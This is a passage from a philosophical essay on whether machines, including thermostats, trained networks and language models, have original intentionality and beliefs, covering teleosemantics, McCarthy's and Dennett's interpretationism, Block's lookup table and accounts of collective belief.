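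The theory doesn't always determine exactly what the content is. The signal also helped earlier frogs to catch flies, and small dark moving things. If it means "small dark moving thing", it isn't wrong about the pellet. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, mentions Fodor's complaint that functions leave content indeterminate in this way. One response is to look at whatever uses the signal. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which discusses what machine-learning researchers mean by "representation", says that a state's function depends partly on what causes it and partly on the parts of the system that use it. Small dark things are useful to the frog's stomach only when they are food, which favours "food" over "small dark thing" but doesn't decide between "food" and "fly". Dennett thought that beyond a certain point there is no further fact about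 the content.

Another difficulty is Swampman, an imaginary being who forms by chance and is physically identical to an ordinary person. He has no evolutionary history, so on a strict version of the theory his states have no functions and he has no thoughts, although he behaves as if he did. *The Concept of Representation in ML* cites the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who loosened the theory's ties to evolution. This matters for machines too, because they have no biological evolutionary history.

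Millikan had her own way of explaining how things without ancestors can have functions. A chameleon has a mechanism whose function is to match its skin to whatever it is sitting on. If it sits on a tablecloth, the resulting pattern has the function of matching that tablecloth, even if no chameleon has ever produced that pattern before. Millikan called this a derived function, because the pattern gets it from the mechanism's function and the present surroundings. In her view, a human intention is also a product of biological mechanisms, and its function is to bring about what the person intends. A tool made to carry out an intention gets a derived function from that intention.

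The thermostat gets its function from its makers' purposes, whose own functions go back to evolution. Millikan's theory therefore supports the ordinary view that simple artefacts depend on people, but it doesn't follow that everything in an artefact does. Perhaps some of an artefact's states could get functions the way the frog's signals did.

### Functions from learning

Fred Dretske thought that this could happen through learning. He noted that a ringing doorbell normally means that someone is pressing the button, much as smoke means fire. In this sense, if a short circuit rings the bell, the ring doesn't mean that anyone is there, so this kind of meaning can never be false. Yet we do say that the bell gave a false signal. Dretske explained that we have given the bell the function of signalling visitors, and that if we had wanted it for something else, its ring might have meant something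 else. He wanted to know how a state could have the function of indicating something without anyone having assigned it.

A jay may eat a few poisonous butterflies and get sick. Some state of its brain occurs whenever it sees butterflies with their wing pattern, and the bird's experiences change its brain so that this state now makes it turn away. The state has acquired this function because of what it indicates. If a harmless butterfly with similar wings triggers the state, the state is mistaken, and we can explain why without appealing to a designer's purpose.

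When Dennett raised the survival robot with him, Dretske replied that people could build an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it when it was created. The functions that engineers planned for the robot would be merely assigned, however well they had predicted its surroundings. But some of its states could acquire functions through what happened to it during its first years of service.

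Fodor objected that Dretske needed a sharp line between a period of learning, when a state is still getting its meaning, and a later period when it can be wrong. He questioned whether anything marks the end of learning. Dretske accepted that his account leaves no room for innate representations, because he thought there were no innate concepts or beliefs. Dennett found this implausible. He argued that if learning can give a state a function during an animal's life, natural selection should be able to do the same over the history of a species.

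Dennett's objection shows that learning may not be the only source of functions, but it doesn't rule learning out as a source. Fodor's objection is stronger against animals than against many trained machines, because there is no moment when a jay stops learning. Engineers usually stop training a neural network and then use it with its weights fixed, although they may train it again later, which complicates matters.

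### A rule, a thermostat and a trained network

The differences between these theories are easier to see in three simple devices. A programmer writes a rule that moves any email containing the word "prize" to a junk folder. The rule has the function she chose for it. If a historian had written the same rule to collect emails about the Nobel Prize, finding the word would mean that an email was worth reading.

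A thermostat is mostly like this, but it also partly resembles the chameleon. If the cat knocks the dial to 26, the thermostat acquires the function of warming the hall to 26 degrees, although no designer or user chose that temperature. On Millikan's theory, this is a derived function. It is new only in the way the chameleon's pattern is new, because the makers chose the general function of warming the room to whatever temperature the dial shows.

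Suppose engineers train a neural network on a million emails that people have marked as junk or not. Training produces a unit that becomes active when the sender's name doesn't match the address. None of the engineers had thought of looking for such mismatches. Training has kept the unit because it helps the network sort emails correctly, so the unit seems to have the function of detecting mismatched names.

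One could reply that the engineers did choose this function in a general way. They wanted the training program to find whatever features distinguish junk, and the mismatch detector is one of those, just as 26 degrees is one of the temperatures on the dial. This is a reasonable use of Millikan's theory. But suppose students had run the same program on the same emails as an exercise, without wanting a junk filter. The unit would have appeared for the same reason and would do the same thing. If a history of being kept for its effects is enough to give a state a function, the unit has this function whatever anyone wanted. The "prize" rule has no such history, so its function depends on its author's purpose.

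This doesn't make the whole network independent of people. When the network puts an email in the junk folder, its output might mean "this is junk" or "people would mark this as junk". It is hard to tell which from the training, because people's marks were the measure of success. If people had regularly marked their bank's security warnings as junk, the training would have rewarded the network for doing the same, but the engineers would call it a mistake. We may still need the engineers' purposes to say what the output means, even if we don't need them for the mismatch detector.

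### Is training learning, selection or design?

The same questions arise for a language model. It begins as a network with random weights, which are numbers that set how strongly the network's parts affect one another. During pre-training, the network receives a piece of text and assigns probabilities to possible next words or word-parts. A formula called the loss function measures how far these predictions were from the word or word-part that actually came next. Using a method called gradient descent, the training program works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats the process with more text.

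*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) think that neither evolution nor design is a good model. ChatGPT has no ancestors and doesn't reproduce. Programmers designed the code that creates the untrained network, but they can't survey all the training text, or predict or understand the final weights. Cappelen and Dever therefore say that the system gets its aims from its "developmental history". As they describe it, a weighting is "born" and confronts the training data, and later weightings inherit more from it if it scores well. They think it would be unacceptably anthropocentric to say that feedback can create aims in evolution but not in training.

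Cappelen and Dever's description makes training sound more like evolution than it is. Ordinary gradient descent involves no population of rival networks leaving different numbers of descendants. The program calculates how to change a single network. This is closer to how an individual animal learns, and Cappelen and Dever themselves compare ChatGPT with children who pick up truthful habits from the talk around them. But teleosemantics doesn't obviously require a population. It requires states that exist because of what they do, and gradient descent strengthens a connection because doing so reduces the loss.

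A critic could still say that the jay learns from its own misfortunes, whereas nothing good or bad happens to a network when its loss changes. That may be a reason to deny that the network wants anything, but it is a weaker reason to deny that its states have functions. Dretske needed to find a function that nobody assigned, and it isn't clear why such a function must depend on something the learner enjoys or suffers.

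Training can be called design because engineers choose the network's structure, the training text and the loss function. Breeders have similar control over hens. If a farmer breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs, later hens will lay more eggs. But if he had eaten the poor layers first because he disliked them, with no thought of improving the flock, the result could have been the same, and the hens' organs would have the same functions. His plan matters because it affects which hens he keeps. In the same way, engineers can design a training process without choosing the functions of the states it produces, and those functions can come from something like learning or selection.

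To explain what function training gives a language model, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes pre-training from fine-tuning. Pre-training makes a model produce probable continuations of a text. These are often true and sensible, but pre-training doesn't penalize them when they are false. Fine-tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to give good answers, tends to select against false or incoherent answers because they are false or incoherent. On this view, fine-tuning gives a model a function of answering appropriately.

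Cappelen and Dever give pre-training a larger role. Much of the text on the internet comes from people who were trying to say something true. They argue that these millions of intentions helped to cause a largely true body of text and are also "constitutively effective" in making truth an aim of the trained network. If the same text had come from people who didn't care about truth, the network would have had exactly the same weights but, it seems, a different aim. Its aim would then depend on people's intentions, as the coin device's content does, which is a surprising consequence for defenders of machine minds to accept. The account based on fine-tuning is less likely to have this consequence, because what matters there is which answers the process rewards.

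Fine-tuning often depends on people too, for instance when they judge a model's answers. If a state's function consists in its history, and that history includes people's judgements, the function consists partly in facts about people. That doesn't mean the state borrows its content from them. A moth's markings have the function of hiding it from birds because birds with certain eyes and brains overlooked moths with those markings. The function depends on what birds perceive, but the moth didn't borrow its camouflage from the birds' minds.

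*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics, which explains content by function, can explain the content of states in a system already organised to use content, but not how such a system first arises. How it arises is a fair question about a network that starts with random weights, and nobody can point to the adjustment at which the network's states first meant something. But the same question arises for the first animals with representations, so it gives us no special reason to think the network's content comes from people.

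The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod proposes that language models' words have intentionality in Millikan's sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that even if they do, this doesn't show that models produce those words intentionally, and so can't justify ascribing mental states to them. The objection also applies to internal states. The mismatch detector in the junk filter may have a function that no one chose, and even a content, but the filter would need more than that to believe anything.

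### Whether humans have what ChatGPT lacks

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They begin with observations they think we should take at face value, such as that it understands and answers our questions. When critics object that ChatGPT lacks something a mind needs, Cappelen and Dever usually reply that it has it or that a mind doesn't need it. They also insist that a requirement is unfair if humans don't meet it either.

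To examine original intentionality, they imagine a woman, Alex, who thinks, "Quarks come in three colors". She could think this only after learning some of the language of physics, and her thought is about quarks because the sentence already was, so the thought's content looks derived. Even her beliefs about what she sees, which may seem more original, owe their content to something outside her, because evolution selected her perceptual system to represent what it does. Alex obviously has beliefs, so if their content is derived, derived content can't prevent ChatGPT from having beliefs.

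Someone might insist that Alex's thought about quarks is original after all. Cappelen and Dever consider several reasons for saying this and claim that each applies equally to ChatGPT. If her thought is original because of her causal and social connections with quarks, ChatGPT has such connections too, through its training text. If it is original because she could use the word "quark" to mean something else, ChatGPT can also give a word a new meaning when asked. And if it is original because it is a belief, they say we should conclude that ChatGPT's states are original too. This last argument will persuade only people who already accept that ChatGPT has beliefs.

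The argument about Alex has the same weakness as Dennett's argument about the robot. Cappelen and Dever take derived intentionality to be content that originates outside the thing that has it, so their definition concerns where content comes from. Searle's charge against computers was that the meaning of their symbols consists in people's interpretations. Alex got her thought about quarks from others, but its content may not consist in how anyone interprets her. Answering Searle requires showing that a language model's states, like hers, would have their content even if nobody interpreted them, and the fact that Alex learned from other people doesn't show this. The account of functions from training is a better start than the comparison with Alex, because those functions could fix the content without anyone's interpretation.

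Cappelen and Dever acknowledge Searle's reply that he used "intrinsic" to mean the real thing, as opposed to sentences, pictures "etc." They answer that they can't tell what the "etc." covers and see no principled reason why it should include a language model's states but not ours, and it is fair to ask Searle for one.

Cappelen and Dever give a similar answer to people who say that a model's goals really belong to its trainers. Parents often instil interests in their children, and those interests are still the children's own. They say a model can also choose a goal, if someone gives it a chess position and asks it to decide whether to play to win or to lose. The comparison with children shows that a goal can come from somebody else and still be one's own. But a child who learned to love chess from her mother can keep playing after her mother has lost interest, and for reasons her mother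 never had. The survival robot could do something similar if another robot talked it out of its mission. The chess example is weaker, because the model chooses only when a user asks it to. Cappelen and Dever reply that people don't choose most of their interests on the basis of an earlier interest either.

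## Ascribing beliefs as a way of explaining behaviour

Someone playing chess against a computer can often guess its next move by asking what a player who wanted to win would do. She doesn't need to know who wrote the program or why. Interpretationists think that anything has beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, its makers' purposes matter only through their effect on what it does.

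### McCarthy's conditions

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) said that we can legitimately ascribe a mental quality to a machine if doing so tells us the same thing about the machine as it would tell us about a human being. Whether the ascription is useful is a separate matter, and depends on whether it helps us to see how the machine is built, to explain or predict what it does, or to fix or improve it. He thought that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but not very useful. He gave it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, whether about the battle of Waterloo or about whether the heating is on, and no understanding of the concept "too cold". When we say that the thermostat believes the room is too cold, we are using the whole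 sentence, in our own words, to pick out a state of the device.

Engineers can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs was more useful with complicated programs, even for someone with a full listing of the code, because a program's current state is usually hidden and simulating the program might be "a billion times too slow". His example was time-sharing systems, which divided one computer among many users. If such a system won't run somebody's program, perhaps it believes that he has used up his quota, or that he has just had his turn. A technician can often test these hypotheses while knowing very little about how the system works inside.

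McCarthy set conditions on ascribing beliefs to machines. Let B be a way of assigning beliefs to a machine, so that B(s, p) is true if the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. He listed what makes a B good, because he thought no single B could define belief for every machine. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, include some of their own obvious consequences, and change sensibly when new information comes in. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two assignments explain the behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so a stone that does nothing gets no beliefs. A machine then believes p in state s if B(s, p) is true for every reasonably good B.

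This last step makes it hard to say what the thermostat believes. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) suggested telling a child that a candle under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot". But we could instead assign the thermostat beliefs and a goal that concern only the air around the strip, so that the candle causes no mistake. This seems to explain its behaviour just as well, with the same number of beliefs. If both assignments are reasonably good, the thermostat believes neither that the room is too hot nor that the air around the strip is, because neither belief appears in both. McCarthy expected that practical systems would rarely have radically different assignments that were equally good. These two aren't radically different, but the thermostat is mistaken under only one of them. We could choose the first because people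 want warm rooms, but then what the thermostat believes would depend on people's purposes after all.

McCarthy used the candle to answer Searle, who had dismissed the idea that thermostats have beliefs. Searle also enjoyed telling people about the thermostat's three beliefs, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024). McCarthy replied that he had never meant that telephones, light switches and calculators all have beliefs. Ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only if it is the best way for somebody to express what they know about the system, and the beliefs must meet conditions like his. Cars are more complicated than thermostats, but it is hard to find any beliefs or goals to ascribe to them, so complexity isn't the test. He compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to deal with a single apple, but arithmetic would be awkward if it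 started at two.

The comparison explains why a theory of belief might include very simple cases, but not why it should include thermostats and exclude light switches. We could ascribe to a light switch the belief "they want the light on", which would be false if a cat had knocked the switch. That belief is consistent, comes from an input and leads to suitable action. McCarthy could reply that nobody learns anything by ascribing it, but he also said that engineers don't need to ascribe beliefs to thermostats.

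### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971) had reached similar views a few years earlier in *Intentional Systems*, which described three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of nature to the computer's physical state. This would work in principle but would take far too long, so people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, we assume that the computer will work as designed, and we work through its program to find its next move. From the intentional stance, we assume that it will make the best move it can, given its goals and information, and we look for that move ourselves.

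Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine as if it were an intelligent human player. But someone who assumes that the machine plays rationally won't foresee the blunder if a flaw in its program makes it give away its queen in certain positions. We can still change stances whenever we like, treating the machine as a rational opponent during the game and as a piece of wiring when it needs repair.

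We use the intentional stance on animals too. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict which way it will go, even if we know nothing about its brain. According to Dennett, we could predict the behaviour of creatures on a distant planet in the same way, if we had reason to think that natural selection had shaped them.

McCarthy agreed with most of this but thought that Dennett had ascribed too much to chess programs. Their beliefs, he said, were almost always about particular positions rather than chess in general, which explained many of the programs' weaknesses. Interpretationists who disagree about what a machine believes can therefore check their claims against its behaviour. A program that believed general principles of chess should apply them in unfamiliar positions, but McCarthy thought that the programs of his day couldn't even represent such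 principles.

Dennett said that we treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of where they came from, what they are made of and whether they are conscious. He seemed to take a different view later, when he said that the coin machine's state meant "quarter" or "quarter-balboa" depending on what its owners wanted it for. But the coin machine does so little that its behaviour fits either description, while a chess computer's behaviour rules out far more descriptions. For instance, anyone who assumed that the computer wanted to lose would soon predict its moves wrongly.

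### Beliefs that come in patterns

Donald Davidson, another philosopher who influenced interpretationism, explained why an interpreter has to assume that people are rational. Suppose a traveller hears a stranger utter an unknown sentence whenever it rains. To find out what the sentence means, she needs to know what the stranger believes when he says it, but to find out what he believes, she needs to know what his sentences mean. Davidson proposed that she assume the stranger is mostly right and consistent, and look for the beliefs and meanings that together make the best sense of everything he says and does. He thought this assumption was necessary because, if most of what we ascribed to the stranger were absurd, we would have no reason to think that any of it was about rain.

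It follows that nobody can have just one belief. Someone who believes the kettle is boiling must also have some beliefs about water and heat, and must be ready to draw conclusions from them. Davidson went further and held that only creatures with language have beliefs, which rules out the mouse as well as the thermostat.

McCarthy (1983) had a practical reason for requiring less. He pointed out that if we define a mind as having most of the qualities of the human mind, we will conclude that present machines have no minds, and we will lose the help that ordinary psychology could give us in understanding them. He preferred to consider one mental quality at a time. But he agreed with Davidson that we should judge a whole set of beliefs together, so they differed mainly about how large and how connected the set has to be. Three beliefs about a room seem too few to give the word "room" the definite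 meaning Davidson wanted.

Davidson also argued that we couldn't define an artificial man's mental states in physical terms even if we knew exactly how he was built. McCarthy accepted this for definitions that match each belief with a physical state, but didn't think it applied to his own method of setting conditions that a good assignment of beliefs must meet. If they are right, knowing a machine's complete design isn't enough to know what it believes, because one still has to find the assignment that makes sense of its behaviour.

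### What counts as a good explanation

It isn't enough that an explanation seems good to somebody. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), which uses interpretationism to argue that language models may have attitudes, gives three measures of how well a hypothesis explains behaviour:

1. Accuracy: how often its predictions come true.
2. Power: how wide a range of circumstances it makes predictions about, where we can specify those circumstances without using the hypothesis.
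3. Tractability: how easy it is to work the predictions out.

A hypothesis has to do well enough on all three taken together, and how well is enough may depend on the other explanations available.

Someone could say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground. This explanation is very tractable but has almost no power, because we can't tell when an apple wants to reach the ground except by watching it fall. Explaining the fall by gravity takes more work, but it is more accurate and covers many more cases.

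If we suppose that a person buying a cup of coffee wants coffee and believes that the café sells it, we can predict that she will probably not want more after three cups, may come back tomorrow, and will go elsewhere if she hears that the café has closed. Atomic physics might predict her movements more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation. Shivering and slips of the tongue need some other explanation, but they don't refute the hypothesis that she has beliefs and desires, because so much else that she does fits it.

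ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, looked for keywords in what people typed and turned their sentences into questions and remarks. Some users felt that it understood them. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* argues that they were wrong even by interpretationist standards, because treating ELIZA as a table of stock responses predicts its behaviour more accurately, including its mistakes. Someone who thought that ELIZA remembered her brother's illness, for example, would expect it to take the illness into account ten minutes later. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) explains that Weizenbaum recognised that the program had no way of assigning meaning to a conversation and that its users did all the interpreting.

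Ascribing beliefs works better for the thermostat than for the apple, because we can measure a room's temperature independently of what we say the thermostat believes. But a physical description of its strip and contact is just as easy to use, and also predicts what will happen if we hold a candle near it. *AI Wellbeing* reports that interpretationists like Dennett respond to the case of thermometers by requiring that an ascription explain a thing's behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact would. By that standard, a thermostat probably has no beliefs, unless it controls something much more complicated than a boiler.

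### Whether beliefs need an interpreter

These measures don't depend on a maker's purposes, but they do seem to depend on a predictor. Dennett wrote in 1971 that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" trying to explain and predict it. If having beliefs is relative in this way, all beliefs depend on interpreters, including human beliefs. The woman in the café would believe that it sells coffee only in relation to people who find it convenient to ascribe that belief to her.

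The strongest version of this idea, that a thing has beliefs only if somebody actually interprets it, can't be right, for much the same reason that not all meaning can be borrowed. Interpreting something involves having beliefs about it, so the first interpreter would have needed an earlier one.

A weaker version says only that a thing has beliefs relative to a certain kind of predictor, whether or not any such predictor exists. Tractability seems to support this, because how easy a prediction is depends on who is making it. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that vastly intelligent aliens might predict every human movement from physics alone, so they would not need to ascribe beliefs and desires to us. On the weaker version, we might then have beliefs relative to one another but not relative to the aliens.

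Dennett answered that the aliens would be missing something real. They could predict the exact path of the woman's hand as she paid for her coffee. But unless they noticed that she wanted coffee, they wouldn't see that she would also have got it with a card instead of coins, or at the next café if this one had been shut. Her movements would have been different in each case, and only describing them in terms of what she wants shows what they have in common.

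In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) developed this answer into what he called mild realism. He observed that successful prediction depends on there being "some order or pattern in the world to exploit" (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2015). According to *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, he based the idea of a pattern on whether data can be compressed. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 contain a pattern, because a short rule produces all of them. A million random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. The pattern in the first series would exist even if nobody had noticed it. Similarly, a few beliefs and desires may summarise a huge number of a person's movements, and on this reading the interpreter only finds those beliefs and desires.

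Dennett did not always make this clear. In 1971 he said that his definition did not claim that chess computers "really" have beliefs, and that calling them beliefs or "Intentional whatnots" made no difference to the predictions. He later called his view "instrumentalism", which suggests that beliefs are just tools for prediction. Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, reports that Dennett came to regard this as "a tactical error" because he had always been a sort of realist. But Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote the end of his 1987 book, where he sketched an emerging consensus that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs". Millhouse (2021) thinks that even the theory of real patterns leaves it unclear how much of a realist Dennett was. Mild realism is still the position he worked out most fully,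 and the one that makes beliefs independent of interpreters.

Millhouse suggests judging whether a pattern is really in a physical system by how hard it is to interpret the system faithfully as having it. He argues that if the pattern is really there, a short program can do the interpreting. This helps answer the worry that a determined enough interpreter could find a pattern anywhere, for example by matching the vibrations of the atoms in a stone with the moves of a famous chess game. To find the game in the stone, we would need a list that matched each vibration with a move, and the list would already contain the whole game.

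People still decide how accurate an explanation has to be before we speak of belief. But its accuracy doesn't depend on us, just as a mountain's height doesn't depend on how high we say a hill must be to count as a mountain. A more serious difficulty is that two short interpretations can fit the same behaviour. In Haugeland's example of the pegs and dominoes, we still seem to need to look at how people use the moves to say which game they belong to. This is less of a problem for the woman in the café, because she picks up real cups.

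### Can a useful ascription be false?

Searle would say that this account leaves out the difference between having a belief and behaving as if one had it. A gardener may find it useful to think that the ivy wants light, but that doesn't make it true.

Part of the reply is that most as-if talk explains very little. But ascribing beliefs and intentions to chess computers explains a good deal, and a very successful explanation can still be false. For example, navigators can find their position by treating the stars as points on a huge sphere that turns around the earth. This does well on accuracy, power and tractability, even though there is no such sphere.

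An interpretationist should accept the example and ask which part of the navigator's method is false. The method works because the stars do appear in those directions at those times. Its only false claim is that they are all fixed to one sphere. Searle thinks that saying something "believes" also claims more than that its behaviour fits a pattern, and interpretationists disagree. The dispute is therefore partly about what we mean when we say that someone believes something. We might also mean that the belief is an inner state that causes what the person does. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) calls this strong realism, and argues that we don't have enough reason either to accept it or to think that everyday talk about belief assumes it. People ascribed beliefs to one another correctly when they had quite wrong ideas about what was inside the head, which suggests that the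 everyday notion of belief assumes little in particular about what is there. But they may still have assumed that something inside the head caused the behaviour.

McCarthy (1987) tried to avoid the argument by speaking, in *Themes from John Searle*, of "weak" beliefs and goals, internal states connected with a machine's behaviour in some of the ways that our beliefs are connected with our behaviour. (Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" in a similar way for language models.) McCarthy imagined a heating system that adjusts each room to suit whoever is in it. A parent might tell a child that if she carries her grandfather's pipe into her bedroom, the system will think he has come with her and make the room as warm as he likes it. This explanation works whether or not the system has what Searle would call a real belief. However, McCarthy admitted that the distinction between weak and genuine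 mental qualities wasn't clear to him.

It isn't obvious which of these the parent means. The paper that gave us John and his belief about a robot questions an assumption that researchers on human-robot interaction often make, that people can ascribe a belief to a robot without taking the belief to be real, much as people watching a film of moving triangles say that one is chasing another. It argues that, on a plausible account of ascribing, a person who ascribes a mental state already holds some view about its reality. He may think that the robot really has the state, that something non-mental makes the statement true, or that it is true only within a story. Somebody who merely decides to talk about a robot's beliefs in order to predict its behaviour isn't ascribing beliefs in this sense, because he can use an assumption without believing it. The paper reports no new experiments, but its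 distinctions suggest that when people say on a questionnaire that a robot "wants" something, we may not learn what mental states they think it has.

### The giant lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to show that behaving intelligently is not enough to make a thing intelligent. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person types again, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It would converse as well as a person for an hour just by looking up lines. Block concluded that it had no intelligence of its own, and that whether a thing is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

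The three measures exclude ELIZA but not Block's machine. The machine does look up its answers, but knowing this doesn't help us predict them unless we have the table. If the person talking to it made just a hundred remarks and chose each from ten possibilities, the table would have to cover 10<sup>100</sup> conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. By far the most practical way to predict the machine would be to treat it as a speaker with beliefs.

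Judging by these numbers, nobody could ever build the machine, but smaller tables exist. Chess programs use tables that give the result of best play for every position with seven or fewer pieces on the board. A program playing from such a table just looks up its moves, and its opponent should still expect it to win whenever it can. One could reply that our concept of belief needn't give sensible results for impossible things, but that reply wouldn't cover these programs.

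Another reply is to require more than good explanations of behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* describes a view that the philosopher William Child calls supplemented interpretationism, which says that being interpretable as a believer is enough for having beliefs only when certain background conditions hold. One such condition could be that the system doesn't store each of its responses separately. This would exclude Block's machine without requiring anything like a human brain, so aliens with a very different anatomy could still have beliefs. But we would have to look inside the system to check this condition, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* does when it considers a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act.

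A defender of pure interpretationism might say instead that the beliefs belong to Block's programmers. They decided which replies were sensible, so their beliefs best explain the machine's conversation, just as a writer's beliefs best explain a letter. But this makes the explanation depend on the machine's makers, which pure interpretationism was supposed to avoid. It also doesn't work for the chess tables. No one chose their entries, because a program calculated them backwards from checkmate, and some of the winning lines last for hundreds of moves that even grandmasters can't explain. Anyone who denies that a program using such a table wants to win therefore needs a reason other than that people worked out its moves.

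## What makes it true that an institution believes something

A company's decisions come from people with opinions of their own, whereas the entries in a chess table are nobody's opinions. If a newspaper reports that a bank believes interest rates will fall, the obvious explanation is that people at the bank believe this. It is harder to say which people have to believe it, how many, and whether anyone there has to.

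### Adding up the members' beliefs

The simplest answer is Quinton's view that statements about a group's beliefs or intentions are indirectly about all or most of its members. Philosophers call this a summative account. *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, by the philosopher List, quotes Quinton's example that the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions if all or most industrial workers are.

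It works well for groups that never do anything together. Climate scientists believe that humans are changing the climate if enough of them believe it. But List points out that the group's attitude depends on how we combine the individual views. Suppose half of a bank's economists put the chance of a recession at 20 per cent and the other half put it at 80. Their average estimate is 50 per cent, although none of them holds that view. So a group's attitude can pass the lone-attitude test even when it is only a statistic.

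A market can also combine people's opinions. In the Iowa election market, a bet on the Democratic candidate paid a dollar if the Democrat won and nothing otherwise. Someone indifferent to risk who thought the Democrat had a 60 per cent chance of winning would pay up to 60 cents for the bet. A price of 60 cents could therefore count as the market's degree of confidence in a Democratic win, even for someone who doesn't think the market has a mind.

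Summative accounts do less well with organised groups. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes a philosophy department whose members all believe that eating meat is immoral, but keep quiet because they fear how their colleagues and students would react. We probably wouldn't say that the department believes eating meat is immoral, even though all its members do.

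One could add that the belief must be common knowledge, meaning that the members know that most of them hold it, know that the others know this, and so on. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued that this isn't enough either. Suppose a company sets up one committee to write a dress code and another to assess its new phones, and the same people happen to sit on both. They all think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and they all know that they agree. The dress code committee may well believe this too, but the phone committee has no view about spandex. Since the members and their private beliefs are the same, something else must make the difference. Angelo Corlett has defended the simple summative account against examples like this, but according to the encyclopedia most theorists agree with Gilbert.

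A group can also seem to believe something that none of its members believes. In the encyclopedia's example, politicians vote to ban an abortion procedure because their constituents demand it, although none of them personally thinks the procedure should be illegal. This example is less convincing, because the vote may show only that the group intends to ban the procedure.

Intentions are also a problem for summative accounts. Searle imagined people in a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain, and actors who make the same movements as part of a play. The people in the park each intend to reach the shelter, but only the actors intend to do something together. The philosopher Michael Bratman tried to explain the difference without introducing a new kind of intention or a group mind. On his view, two people intend to wash the dishes together if each intends that they wash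 the dishes, each intends that they do so because of both these intentions and through compatible plans, and all this is common knowledge between them. If each insists on a different detergent, their plans are incompatible and they have no shared intention.

Critics objected that a person can't intend what "we" will do, because the other person's part isn't up to her. Bratman replied that people do intend things that others must carry out, as when parents intend that their children go to college. But the parents intend to do something themselves that will get the children there, and it isn't clear that someone at the sink has the same control over the person next to her.

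### Joint commitment

Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, proposed that a group believes something when its members jointly accept it. She later explained this as a joint commitment to believe it "as a body", which roughly means acting together as a single believer would. On her account, the commitment begins once each member has shown the others that they are willing to take part, and silence is often enough to show this. After that, no member can cancel it alone.

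The members don't have to believe the thing themselves. But if one of them contradicts it while speaking for the group, the others have a right to object, unless she makes clear that she is giving her personal opinion. This explains why the phone committee has no view about spandex, since its members committed themselves to a view about clothes only as the dress code committee. It also explains why the philosophy department doesn't believe that eating meat is immoral, because no one there has ever shown willingness to treat this as the department's view.

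Gilbert supported her account with the example of two people who go for a walk together. If one of them turns off the path without a word, the other can fairly complain. That is hard to explain if each merely intended to walk and expected the other to do the same.

However, a commitment may outlast the attitude it was supposed to explain. Gilbert thought that if two people set out for somewhere and both privately give up on getting there, they still jointly intend to get there until one of them says so. Roelofs disagrees in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, and thinks this seems right only because the commitment still binds them both. Similarly, if two people promise each other to go to a party and then both decide to stay at home, their promises still bind them, but it would be odd to say that they intend to go.

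Roelofs also reports K. Brad Wray's objection that Gilbert's group beliefs are really acceptances. A person can't make herself believe that an insurer will pay a claim just because it would be convenient, but she can decide to accept it, meaning that she plans as if it were true. A committee that votes to proceed as if the insurer will pay seems to be doing the same.

Roelofs ties joint belief more closely to what the members think. On his account, people jointly believe something only if each of them believes it and their beliefs are disposed to lead to joint action when they also share the right desires. Suppose five friends would all like to go to a bar together, but none of them knows that the others would. They all stay at home, so they have the same desire but don't have it jointly. This account explains the behaviour of crowds and groups of friends quite well, but Roelofs treats institutions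 that can hold a view their members reject as a separate kind of case.

Gilbert's account also has trouble with large institutions. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela pointed out that IBM can believe its profits are lower than last year's even if no assembly-line worker has committed himself to anything about profits. Gilbert suggested that her account applies to the board of directors, and that by convention the board's beliefs count as the company's. This reply seems sensible, but it means that the company's belief consists in a joint commitment among only a few of its members, plus whatever gives them the right to settle the matter for everyone else.

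### Accepting a view on the group's behalf

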